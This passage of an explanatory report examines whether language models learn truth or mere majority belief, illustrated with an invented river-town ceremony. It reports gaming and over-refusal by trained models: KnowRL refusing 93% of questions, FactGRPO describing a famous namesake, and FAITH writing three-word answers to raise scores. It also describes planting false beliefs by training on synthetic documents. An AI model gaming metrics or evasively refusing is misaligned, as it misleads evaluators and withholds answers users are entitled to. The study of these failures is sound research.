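Two other studies found related effects in models trained on ordinary text. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), researchers further trained open models on data in which a cue appeared more often with either a wrong answer or the right one. More exposure to the wrong answer strengthened the models' preference for it in all nine runs, though the average effect was about ten times as large in Ministral as in Llama.

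In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all supported one false claim, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained a different model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, on the result. Llama then used the false temperature when writing code for a smart oven. Telling it that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles only slightly reduced its reliance on the claim.

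This worked for most of the 24 false claims they tried, but less well for those that contradicted basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. Whether the documents agreed with the false account and stated it directly mattered much more than how realistic they were. Attributing the claims to well-known institutions, fictional ones or none made no difference. Slocum and colleagues found no strong sign that models learn to trust reliable-looking sources, although earlier work had suggested that they do.

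The model usually learned the false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. These were concentrated in additional training after its normal training had finished, so the number doesn't indicate how many copies of a mistake would have the same effect among the trillions of tokens in a pretraining corpus.

### A ceremony copied from one book

Krestnikov leaves open whether these results hold for subjects with competing real-world knowledge systems, so applying them to minority knowledge is an inference. If they do apply, scattered mistakes about a people may partly cancel out, but a mistake that every outside source repeats would not.

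In an invented example, the people of a river town carry an empty boat through the streets every winter to mark that households have settled the year's debts with each other. In 1908 an ethnographer spent a week there and wrote that the ceremony was a funeral for drowned fishermen. An encyclopedia copied this explanation, a museum copied the encyclopedia, and guidebooks copied the museum. A corpus now contains 80 documents that describe the ceremony as a funeral and 20 by townspeople that connect it to the settling of debts.

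As with the cloth tree, frequency matching gives the outsiders' explanation a probability of 80%, so a system that always returns the most likely answer will never mention the debts.

Suppose instead that the ethnographer never came, and the eighty outsiders make their own guesses, split evenly among eight wrong explanations. Each wrong explanation gets 10% of the model's probability, and the townspeople's explanation gets 20%. The model still gives 80% of its probability to wrong explanations, so a system that samples answers in proportion to their probability will be wrong four times out of five. But a system that returns the most likely answer will now give the townspeople's, because the outsiders no longer agree on a single wrong explanation.

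This arithmetic applies to any subject, but the additional preference that Krestnikov measured against random errors may not. Correct mathematical solutions follow rules that a model can learn and apply to new problems, whereas nothing else predicts why this town carries a boat. The model has to memorise the true explanation just as it memorises the false ones, so the true one may have no advantage beyond its frequency.

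Outsiders' mistakes can also follow a pattern without being identical. If early ethnographers tended to interpret ceremonies with a boat as funerals and ceremonies with water as pleas for rain, their errors would differ from one people to the next, but a model could predict them from visible details. In the experiment, the correct answer lost its advantage under a similar condition, in which one digit determined the error. A model might also apply the pattern to a ceremony that no ethnographer had described.

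Copies of the funeral story would probably take many forms, from a museum label to a novel in which widows walk behind the boat. When Slocum and colleagues varied the kinds of document they used, the model's answers to direct questions about the false claim changed little, but it applied the claim more widely in related tasks. A model trained on varied copies of the funeral story might, for example, advise a visitor to wear black. Unlike an inverse cube law of gravity, the story also contradicts nothing a model would have learned elsewhere.

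Other text could help if it exposed the mistake. When Krestnikov's problems included checks that tied the false rule's results to other mathematics, the smallest models ranked the correct solution higher in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 47.2% without the checks. Krestnikov measured only this pairwise result, not the share. For the boat ceremony, published account books showing that households cleared their debts on that day might help in a similar way.

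Asking several models would be a weak check, because they may all have learned from the same copies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* (ICML 2026) also found that polling models usually didn't make answers more truthful. Models may make the same errors because they learned from the same text, but an attractive wrong option could also mislead models that learned from different text.

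### TruthfulQA and its successors

Researchers had tested whether models repeat popular mistakes well before these experiments. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. They called false answers "imitative falsehoods" if a model's training text makes them likely. The best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The test favoured such results to some extent, because the researchers had dropped questions that this model consistently answered correctly.

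That trend has since ended. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update, reported that newer models seemed to improve with size even before post-training, and that post-training made them more truthful still. The strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level.

The scores have also become harder to trust. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. TruthfulQA's creators replaced that version with one that offers one true and one false answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) then showed that a classifier could pick the true answer 68.9% of the time from six surface features, mainly the number of negative words such as "no" and "not", which are common in corrections of misconceptions. Namjoo and colleagues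 removed the pairs that contributed most to this pattern, which left 476 of 790 and lowered the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%.

The questions are also public, so they end up in training data (*Social Reasoning in Machines*, 2026). A model can score well by avoiding famous myths and still invent facts about other subjects.

Such a test would be hard to build for the boat ceremony. Lin and colleagues counted claims that are true only within a belief system or tradition as false, so the questions would have to be about what the townspeople do and the reasons they give for doing it. They also gave each question a supporting source, such as a Wikipedia page, and the Wikipedia page on this ceremony might well cite the ethnographer.

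## Whether models represent truth internally

TruthfulQA and similar tests examine only what a model writes. A model may write a false statement even though its internal computations contain information that would identify the statement as false. Researchers have been searching for such information since about 2022. They have found enough to refute the claim that models cannot distinguish true from false at all, but it is less clear whether this information represents truth.

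### Probes and truth directions

When a model processes a sentence, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, its activations. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, each list has 4,096 numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these lists to test what information they carry. To build one for truth, they label a set of statements as true or false, such as "The capital of France is Rome". They run each statement through the model, record the activations h, usually at the last token, and choose weights w and a constant b that make

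score = w · h + b

positive for true statements and negative for false ones. If the scores also separate new statements, w is a truth direction. The simplest way to find one is to average the activations of the true statements and subtract the average for the false ones.

Many studies report a probe's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

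In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. Burns and colleagues found a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. They used no labels, relying instead on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Marks and Tegmark showed that subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones was enough to find such a direction. They also shifted activations along it, which made a model more likely to call a false statement true, according to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024). Bürger and colleagues then found that directions fitted to affirmative sentences fail on negated ones.

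In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) tested how well truth directions handle negation in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. A direction fitted to affirmative sentences had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones, so it nearly always ranked a false negated sentence above a true one. This may be because the direction tracks whether a subject and an answer belong together. "The Sun is not a planet" is true, but it pairs the Sun with the wrong word. A direction that combined both kinds of sentence reached an AUC of 0.954 on the negated ones.

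### The case that models do distinguish truth

Probes work well on simple facts. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) report in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a linear probe separated true from altered statements with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and final layers of Llama-3-8B. Probes also work on sentences unlike those in their training data. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on single statements could classify statements joined by "and" and, somewhat less well, "or".

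A model's activations sometimes contain more accurate information than its answers. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), researchers asked language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters for economic statistics. A linear model fitted to the language models' activations, using only a few dozen labelled examples, often gave better estimates than their text answers, especially for less common statistics.

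*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports a more extreme case, from logic. A 0.6-billion-parameter model was asked whether conclusions followed from 600 sets of premises. Each set appeared twice, once with a valid conclusion and once with a conclusion that one edit had made invalid. The model answered "yes" all 1,200 times. A probe trained on arguments with other logical structures separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The AUC was still 0.897 when the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones, so the probe was not relying on vocabulary alone.

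This model could tell a valid argument from an invalid one, although its answers alone would suggest that it could not. This result and the experiments that change a model's answers by shifting its activations are good evidence that models compute something closely related to truth and that it can affect what they write.

### Why predicting text could produce a truth direction

The next-token loss contains no truth signal, so it isn't obvious why training would produce a truth direction. Ravfogel and colleagues propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis: true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. For example, a page containing the claim that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to also contain the claim that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

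Ravfogel and colleagues build on the "persona" account of truthfulness, which holds that models learn to imitate different kinds of writer, some more truthful than others. In earlier versions of that account, a model recognises the kind of writer from style, such as the formal prose of an encyclopedia. Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether a truth direction could arise without stylistic clues.

The training set consists of four-token sequences. Each contains a subject, an answer, a second subject and a second answer, for example "France's capital", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ, both answers are correct. Otherwise, both are drawn at random from the list of all answers. A variable T records which kind of sequence it is, but the model never receives T directly.

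Suppose there are 512 possible answers and ρ is 0.99. A model that has memorised the correct answers but ignores T always gives the correct second answer a probability of about 99%. When the sequence is false, the answer that follows usually has a probability of only 0.01/512, so the loss is 15.6 bits (the same loss as before, in base-2 logarithms). A model that infers T spreads its probability evenly over all 512 answers in that case, so its loss is 9 bits. Inferring T therefore reduces the loss by about 6.6 bits on one sequence in a hundred and by a tiny amount on the others. The average reduction is about 0.08 bits per sequence.

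For a long list of answers, the average saving approaches

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

which is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 and 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99. The saving is greatest when true and false sequences are equally common, but even rare falsehoods give the model some reason to track T. It can infer T by checking whether the first answer matches the one it has memorised for the first subject.

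### Memorisation first, then a truth direction

With ρ at 0.99, a one-layer model learned in two phases. It memorised the answers within the first 1,000 batches. It then gave the memorised second answer a probability close to 1, even after a false first answer. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model began to lower the probability of the memorised answer after a false first answer.

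The direction depends on normalisation, a standard step that rescales each list of activations to a fixed length. Before this step, the activations in the simplest version of the model are a sum of separate contributions from the subject and the answer, and no direction can separate true from false in such a sum. For example, swapping the capitals in the true pairs France–Paris and Peru–Lima gives two false pairs made of the same four contributions. Along any direction, the two false pairs therefore have the same total score as the two true pairs, so no threshold can have both true pairs above it and both false pairs below it.

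But the sums can differ in length. Training adjusts the model so that the contributions of a subject and its memorised answer largely cancel, whereas a mismatch leaves a remainder. Suppose all the activations include a fixed component of size 1, and a mismatch adds a remainder of size 2 at right angles to it. The length is then 1 for a true pair and √5, or about 2.24, for a false one. After normalisation, the fixed component is 1 for the true pair and 0.45 for the false one, so a probe can separate them. The same rescaling makes the model more confident in its memorised second answer after a true pair than after a false one.

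Real models may work differently. Small transformers trained on pairs of simple English facts went through the same two phases, but the phases overlapped in Pythia-6.9B, a larger model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. After 3,000 steps, it completed 24% of the test facts correctly, and a probe for whether the preceding statements were true had an AUC of 0.59. By the end of training, at 143,000 steps, these figures had risen to 88% and 0.83. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation created the truth direction in this model and present their mechanism as one of several possibilities.

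### Evidence from news articles and Llama

Ravfogel and colleagues checked whether falsehoods cluster in real text, using 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each mention of an event. Of the 71,274 mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be certain-false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.090%, about twice as high.

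This is weaker support than it appears, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, and nobody checked whether the article was right. An accurate report that a bridge did not collapse would be labeled certain-false. The result shows that denials tend to cluster in the same articles, but it doesn't show that errors do.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran more direct experiments on Llama-3-8B, in which the model completed sentences about which language a person speaks after reading other sentences that were either true or false. The correct answer was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. The hypothesis predicts this, but a model that continues any pattern in its prompt would do the same. When they shifted the activations in an intermediate layer towards the average for true statements, the probability of the correct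 answer tended to rise, even after false sentences.

### When the most frequent answer is wrong

In the four-token data, "truth" means the answer that appears most often with a subject in training. Ravfogel and colleagues say so, and describe what probes find in large models as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data".

In the river town, most documents call the boat ceremony a funeral, so a model that worked like the one-layer model would memorise that explanation. A townsperson's sentence about debts would not match it, and the truth direction would classify the sentence as false, through the same mechanism as for the capital of France.

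The town also differs from the four-token data, in which false answers are random. The outsiders' documents all agree with the ethnographer, and the townspeople's documents agree with one another. A model could lower its loss by tracking which group a document belongs to, but the loss would not depend on which group was right. This would fit Krestnikov's finding that models did not favour correct mathematics over one consistent false rule.

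How researchers trained a probe also affects whether it would give the wrong answer. If they used statements about capitals and chemical symbols, the true answer was also the common one in nearly every example, so the probe could have learned to detect whether an answer was true or just common. *Truth-value judgment in language models* warns that probes may pick up how common a belief is.

A good test would therefore use a subject on which the training text is mostly wrong. Slocum and colleagues came close when they trained Llama on thousands of documents supporting one false claim. They probed its activations and found that it often represented the false claims much like genuine facts. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, which the funeral story does not do, were more likely to remain distinguishable. The experiment also differs from the town's situation because all the added documents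 about a claim supported it, with no minority giving the correct account.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used beliefs that were once common and are now known to be false. The researchers fitted a direction separating these beliefs from statements that people of the time would also have considered false. This direction was nearly at right angles to the truth direction, so the truth direction does not simply track whether many people once believed something. However, modern writers usually describe such beliefs as mistakes, so most text about them is probably right.

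Nobody appears to have tested the case that matters most for minority knowledge, in which a few documents give the correct account, most repeat a mistake, and none points out the mistake.

### Facts that the model has not learned

Truth directions are also less reliable for unfamiliar facts. Vicidomini compared two ways of finding a direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B. One takes the main direction in which the activations of paired true and false sentences differ, and the other trains an ordinary linear probe on labelled sentences. Their AUCs on new sentences were as follows:

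| Statements | Main direction of difference | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, which includes many obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts, so it had probably not learned many of these facts. Vicidomini concludes that truth spreads over more dimensions when a model hasn't learned a fact. The gap between the columns doesn't establish this, because a trained linear probe also scores statements along a single direction, but one that is better fitted. The lower scores for obscure facts are easier to interpret, and they suggest that probes would do worse on much of a small community's knowledge.

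*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested what probes do with statements that a model can have no information about. The study used 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters and thousands of statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements were true ("The city of Mâcon is located in France"), some were false ("The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador"), and others were about invented things ("The city of Staakess is located in Marbate") and were labelled "neither".

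Standard probes can only classify a statement as true or false, so the researchers added a procedure that let the probes abstain when uncertain. The probes still confidently classified many of the "neither" statements as true or false. They also transferred poorly from one subject to another, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model directly. If a creek's name appears nowhere in a model's training text, such a probe may still confidently classify any explanation of the name as true or false.

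Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad attribute these failures to three assumptions. The first is that true and false lie at opposite ends of one line. When they fitted a separate direction for each, the two were far from exact opposites. The second is that a probe should use only the last token, although the relevant information may appear earlier in the sentence. The third is that researchers' labels match what the model has learned. If researchers used an encyclopedia to label statements about the boat ceremony, they would label the funeral explanation as true and train the probe to classify it as true.

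Their own probe uses every token and has separate classifiers for true, false and neither. It transferred better to new subjects, and shifting activations along its "true" direction changed the models' outputs more than shifting them along a standard direction. Their criticism therefore applies to common probing methods, and their results support the view that models carry some information about truth. However, they define a true statement as one with enough support in what the model learned from its training data. Their invented names are also an imperfect substitute for real gaps in a model's knowledge, because a probe might learn to detect strange names.

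### Whether activations add anything to the output

A model's output includes a probability for each possible answer, as well as the answer it gives. Villuri and colleagues found that the model that always answered "yes" gave "yes" a relatively higher probability when the conclusion was valid. Ranking the conclusions by the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUC of 0.887, compared with the probe's 0.964. The model always answered "yes" because its score for "yes" was higher even when the conclusion was invalid. Moving the threshold between the two answers raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe improved on the output scores by only 0.008.

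When Villuri and colleagues gave a model a navigation puzzle too long for it to solve, the probe and the output scores were both close to chance, at 0.58 and 0.54. For answers that models wrote freely, ten features of the visible text worked at least as well as probes on new data.

Other 2026 studies also found that activations add little to the information available from the question or the output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that accounting for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to information from the output raised the AUC for detecting errors by 0.0016 to 0.0596. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that activations improved predictions of whether an answer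 was correct by at most about three percentage points over features of the question alone. It describes correctness as "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent".

The evidence is mixed. Villuri and colleagues cite an earlier study of factual questions in which activations ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than output probabilities did, with a relative gap of 40%. Their own main experiment concerned logic, where the premises contain everything needed to answer, so the two results may not conflict. Some facts a model has learned may still be easier to find in its activations than in its output.

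*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) also reports an advantage for activations. In five models, a direction fitted to 50 questions chose correct answers more often than the models' probabilities did. However, those probabilities were a weak baseline, choosing correctly on only 35% to 48% of four-option science questions. The advantage also disappeared when a model wrote its own answers to trivia questions. Using the direction to choose among five of its answers gave 35.3% correct, compared with 36.0% when the model took the most likely token at each step.

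The largest gains came on TruthfulQA's popular misconceptions. This could mean that activations are most useful where common text is wrong, which would matter a great deal for the river town. But a direction fitted to science questions raised three small models' TruthfulQA scores by only 5 to 13 points, whereas one fitted to TruthfulQA itself raised them by 38 to 45. If the models had a single direction for truth, the one fitted to science questions should have worked much better. The study also used TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice format, on which a decision tree scored 79.6% without using the questions. The direction fitted to TruthfulQA scored close to that, at about 72% to 81%, so it may reflect how corrections of misconceptions are usually worded.

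## Truth signals added after pretraining

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text. Post-training can add a reward that depends on whether an answer is right. The reward may come from a program that checks the answer, from a person or another model that rates it, or from a comparison with a reference text.

All three can feed into much the same procedure. The model writes several answers to a question, the answers receive scores, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for moving far from the original model. The best trade-off between reward and penalty satisfies, for any two answers,

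new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward / β)

In the river town, the pretrained model gives the funeral explanation 80% and the townspeople's explanation, the settling of debts, 20%, so the odds on debts are 1 to 4. Suppose the scorer gives debts one point and the funeral none, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises the debts explanation from 20% to 65%, even though most documents still contradict it. If the scorer rewards the funeral instead, the debts explanation falls to 3%. Training changes the odds by the same factor in either direction, so the result depends on which explanation the scorer treats as correct.

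### Proof checkers and unit tests

Mathematics has the strongest truth signal. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a program checks that every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. It would reject Krestnikov's false rule, a(b + c) = ab + c, no matter how many documents used it.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the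 Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). People still have to confirm that the theorem, as written in Lean, is the one they meant to prove, but that takes much less work than checking the proof.

Software has a weaker version of this signal. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, accepts a model's repair if the repaired program passes such tests. A faulty repair can therefore pass if nobody wrote a test for the fault.

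Both kinds of check are cheap enough to run on huge numbers of answers, and neither depends on what most people have written.

### A kinship rule and a plant remedy

Suppose the people of an island use one word for a mother and a mother's sister, and forbid marriage between the children of two sisters. A program could check some claims about this system. If a mother's sister counts as a mother, her children count as siblings, so an answer that lists them as possible spouses contradicts the rules.

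But the program needs the rules first, and they serve the same purpose as axioms in Lean. Mathematicians largely agree on their axioms, whereas an outsider may have got the rules wrong. If a visitor mistakenly recorded that the islanders use one word for a mother and a father's sister, a program could derive a complete and consistent set of relatives from that mistake, and it would then reject the islanders' own answers.

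As with the Siddha preparation, a clinical trial could test whether a plant remedy works, but it couldn't show how healers prepare it or when they refuse to give it. A trial also takes months, so it can't score thousands of answers during training. Community members could review a model's answers, but the signal would then be their judgement, which no program could reproduce without a record of what they know.

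### Ratings by people and by other models

In training from human feedback, raters compare two answers and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and use its predictions to score far more answers than people could read. In a common version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

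so a lead of two points corresponds to an 88% chance of winning. The scores record what raters prefer. They are a truth signal only to the extent that raters can tell which answer is true and care about it.

Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on ratings reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which many raters would recognise. But this training can also make a model's answers more appealing and less accurate. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 on ratings of how well its answers followed instructions. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the earlier model's about 74% of the time. However, the share of claims with supporting evidence in the biographies it wrote fell from 53.9% to 51.6%. The original study found a drop of about the same size.

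The raters in that experiment were language models, which is common in this research. Four of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025 used language models for grading. When Amatya and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with another judge, up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA changed. In the boat ceremony example, a model judge may well have learned the funeral story from the same museum labels and guidebooks as the model it grades.

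Human raters can also be poorly placed to recognise local knowledge. Two members of Amatya's team labelled 300 claims from models' answers to check the team's automatic scores. They agreed 78% of the time on whether web evidence supported a claim. They had to use only the evidence shown to them and ignore their own knowledge. This rule is sensible for auditing a fact-checking program, but under it a rater from the river town could have marked the debts explanation as supported only if a search had found a page that confirmed it.

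### Five ways to train for factuality

Factuality training scores answers by comparison instead of by a rater's general impression. Software compares a short answer with a reference answer. For a long answer, it typically splits the text into separate claims and searches for evidence on each. If the evidence supports S of the T claims, the answer's precision is S/T.

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five such methods, first in their original settings and then on a single model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. For the second comparison they asked for biographies, checking each claim against ten web search results, and also used TruthfulQA's questions:

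| Training method | What counts as factual in training | Precision of biographies | TruthfulQA answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | – | 35.1% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | Claims that retrieved text supports | 33.8% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | Claims that retrieved text supports | 34.3% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | Reference answers and Wikipedia pages | 28.1% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | Claims that web results support | 34.2% | 23.1% |
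| FAITH | Short reference answers | 37.4% | 17.0% |

No method brought a substantial improvement. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies because it had learned to write about three words for each, with an average of 0.4 supported claims. FactGRPO made a small gain on a measure that also counts how many relevant facts an answer contains.

The comparison doesn't rule out effective factuality training. The researchers trained each method once, on a fairly small model, and often for less time than in the original work. FactGRPO received about a tenth of its published training. In the original settings, FLAME was again more factually accurate than standard training, though by a smaller margin, and FactAlign's published model still beat the model it started from.

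A model's accuracy score can rise even when it gives fewer correct answers. KnowRL's published model appeared to improve on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with accuracy rising from 2.0% to 5.7%. That score excludes questions the model declines to answer, and refusals had risen from 10% to 93%. Out of 500 questions, the model answered two correctly, down from nine.

FactGRPO's reward had a different flaw. Its main term is S/(T + 1), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so supported claims count even when they are irrelevant. Asked for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa, the model wrote that it could find little, suggested that the user might mean the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa, and described Kiri's career. The answer scored 0.67 for factuality, the same as an answer with ten supported claims out of fourteen. A second run added a reward for relevance,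 but the model behaved much the same because that reward was at most 0.1. Such a reward encourages a model asked about a person with little written about them to describe a famous namesake instead.

### How gaps in a reference become penalties

A fact-checking program of this kind gives the same label to false claims and to true claims it can't find evidence for. Amatya and colleagues measured the effect of this by rechecking the same biographies against each person's English Wikipedia article. The precision of the untrained model's biographies fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The ranking of the five methods also changed.

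Checks that search more widely also reject some supported claims. When the two human auditors agreed with each other, they upheld 97% of the program's acceptances based on web evidence, but only 65% of its rejections. The sample was not representative of all claims, but most of the program's errors in it were rejections of supported claims.

When the reference is used as a reward, the model acquires these gaps. Suppose a model sometimes writes that the boat ceremony is a funeral and sometimes that it marks the settling of debts, which is the townspeople's account. The encyclopedia supports the first claim and has nothing on the second, so the first earns one point and the second earns none. With the same β as before, the chance that a sampled answer gives the townspeople's account falls from 20% to 3%, while the model's factuality score improves.

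The same problem affects subjects on which Wikipedia is accurate but brief. If an article gives only a festival's date, a model gets a higher reward for repeating the date than for explaining what people cook, who leads the singing and why. The model may also learn to leave out correct details, because claims without evidence lower its precision.

Widening the reference to the whole web would help a community that has published its own account where the search can find it. It wouldn't solve the problem for the river town, because the museum and the guidebooks there repeat the encyclopedia.

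### Correcting the probabilities during pretraining

*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) adds a truth signal earlier. It traces many hallucinations to imbalanced text, in which a common fact crowds out a rare one. If a corpus mentions one brand's red shoes a thousand times as often as another brand's blue shoes, a model may learn to answer "red" for both.

Their method starts from a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Paris, capital of, France). They have the model complete many of these facts and record the 20 answers it gives most often to each type of question. Training then raises the probability of the correct object relative to wrong ones from this list, while continuing ordinary next-token prediction on the correct statement. They apply the method to models without post-training, which gained more from it than post-trained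 models did.

On PopQA, a test made up largely of obscure facts, accuracy rose as follows:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 13.1% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 16.3% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 19.4% | 63.4% |

Ordinary further training on the same facts brought the smallest model to only 30.0%, so making the wrong answers less likely helped. Other abilities declined somewhat. The smallest model's score on a collection of hard reasoning tasks fell from 71.8 to 66.1.

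The training facts came from PopQA itself, so these gains mainly measure how well a model absorbs facts already in a database. They don't show that it became better at recognising truth elsewhere. Still, the method is well suited to one problem with minority knowledge, because training can raise the probability of correct answers that the model ranks too low to be of practical use. When asked what Yungay is the capital of, the model ranked the correct answer, Yungay Province, only 29th, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³.

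The same training would make the model less likely to repeat the funeral story if the townspeople supplied the entry for their ceremony, and more likely to repeat it if the entry came from the encyclopedia. The method also treats every answer except the listed one as false, so when two families explain a name differently, at least one explanation is treated as false.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

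Even a test with an accurate answer key can encourage falsehoods if it scores a wrong answer the same as "I don't know". Pretraining leaves a model guessing at facts it has never seen, and Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to remove the guesses, because most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. A model that picks at random from 50 possible meanings of a creek's name expects 0.02 points, which is more than it would get for admitting ignorance.

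If a wrong answer loses L points, a model that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − L(1 − p) when it answers. This is above zero only if p exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of one point, the guess about the creek has an expected score of −0.96, so the model does better to abstain.

Two OpenAI models show how much the rule matters. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%, according to figures that Kalai and colleagues give. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. Per hundred questions, their scores would be:

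| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | 90% | −212 | −651 |

Without a penalty, o4-mini wins despite making almost three times as many errors.

The questions given to these models didn't mention any penalty for wrong answers, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. When they did this with four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the models abstained more as the penalty rose. But at penalties of three and nine, all four still scored below the zero they would have earned by never answering.

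Evaluations have changed little since the first version of this argument in September 2025, when nine of the ten benchmarks reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The version published in *Nature* in spring 2026 still found right-or-wrong grading in the vast majority of popular tests, though it mentions a newer "net score" that subtracts a point for each error. SimpleQA records abstentions separately, but a common summary score, which Amatya and colleagues also report, can still favour guessing. This score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones. On 1,000 questions, FactGRPO scored 0.066 and the untrained model 0.057, although FactGRPO gave about 530 wrong answers against about 150, and only 52 correct answers against 34.

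Penalties would help most with gaps, such as the creek that nobody has written about, and less with the boat ceremony. A model that is 80% confident in the funeral story should still give that answer when an error loses three points, because the threshold for answering is 75%. And if the test's author took the answer from the encyclopedia, the model would be penalized for giving the townspeople's explanation but not for repeating the encyclopedia's mistake.

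### When a user states a belief

Training a model to correct falsehoods can also affect how it treats the person it is talking to. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions that test whether models distinguish whether a claim is true from whether someone believes it. The questions are based on 1,000 sentences, half of them true statements confirmed by sources such as Britannica and NASA, and half altered to make them false. In one task, the user writes "I believe that" followed by one of the sentences, then asks "Do I believe that?", and the right answer is yes whether the sentence is true or false.

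*Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief* (Dolan, 2025) reports results for 24 models, published in November 2025. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the user's belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, fell from over 90% for true beliefs to 14.4% for false ones. Newer models were right 95% of the time when the false belief belonged to someone else, such as "Mary", compared with 62.6% when it was the user's own.

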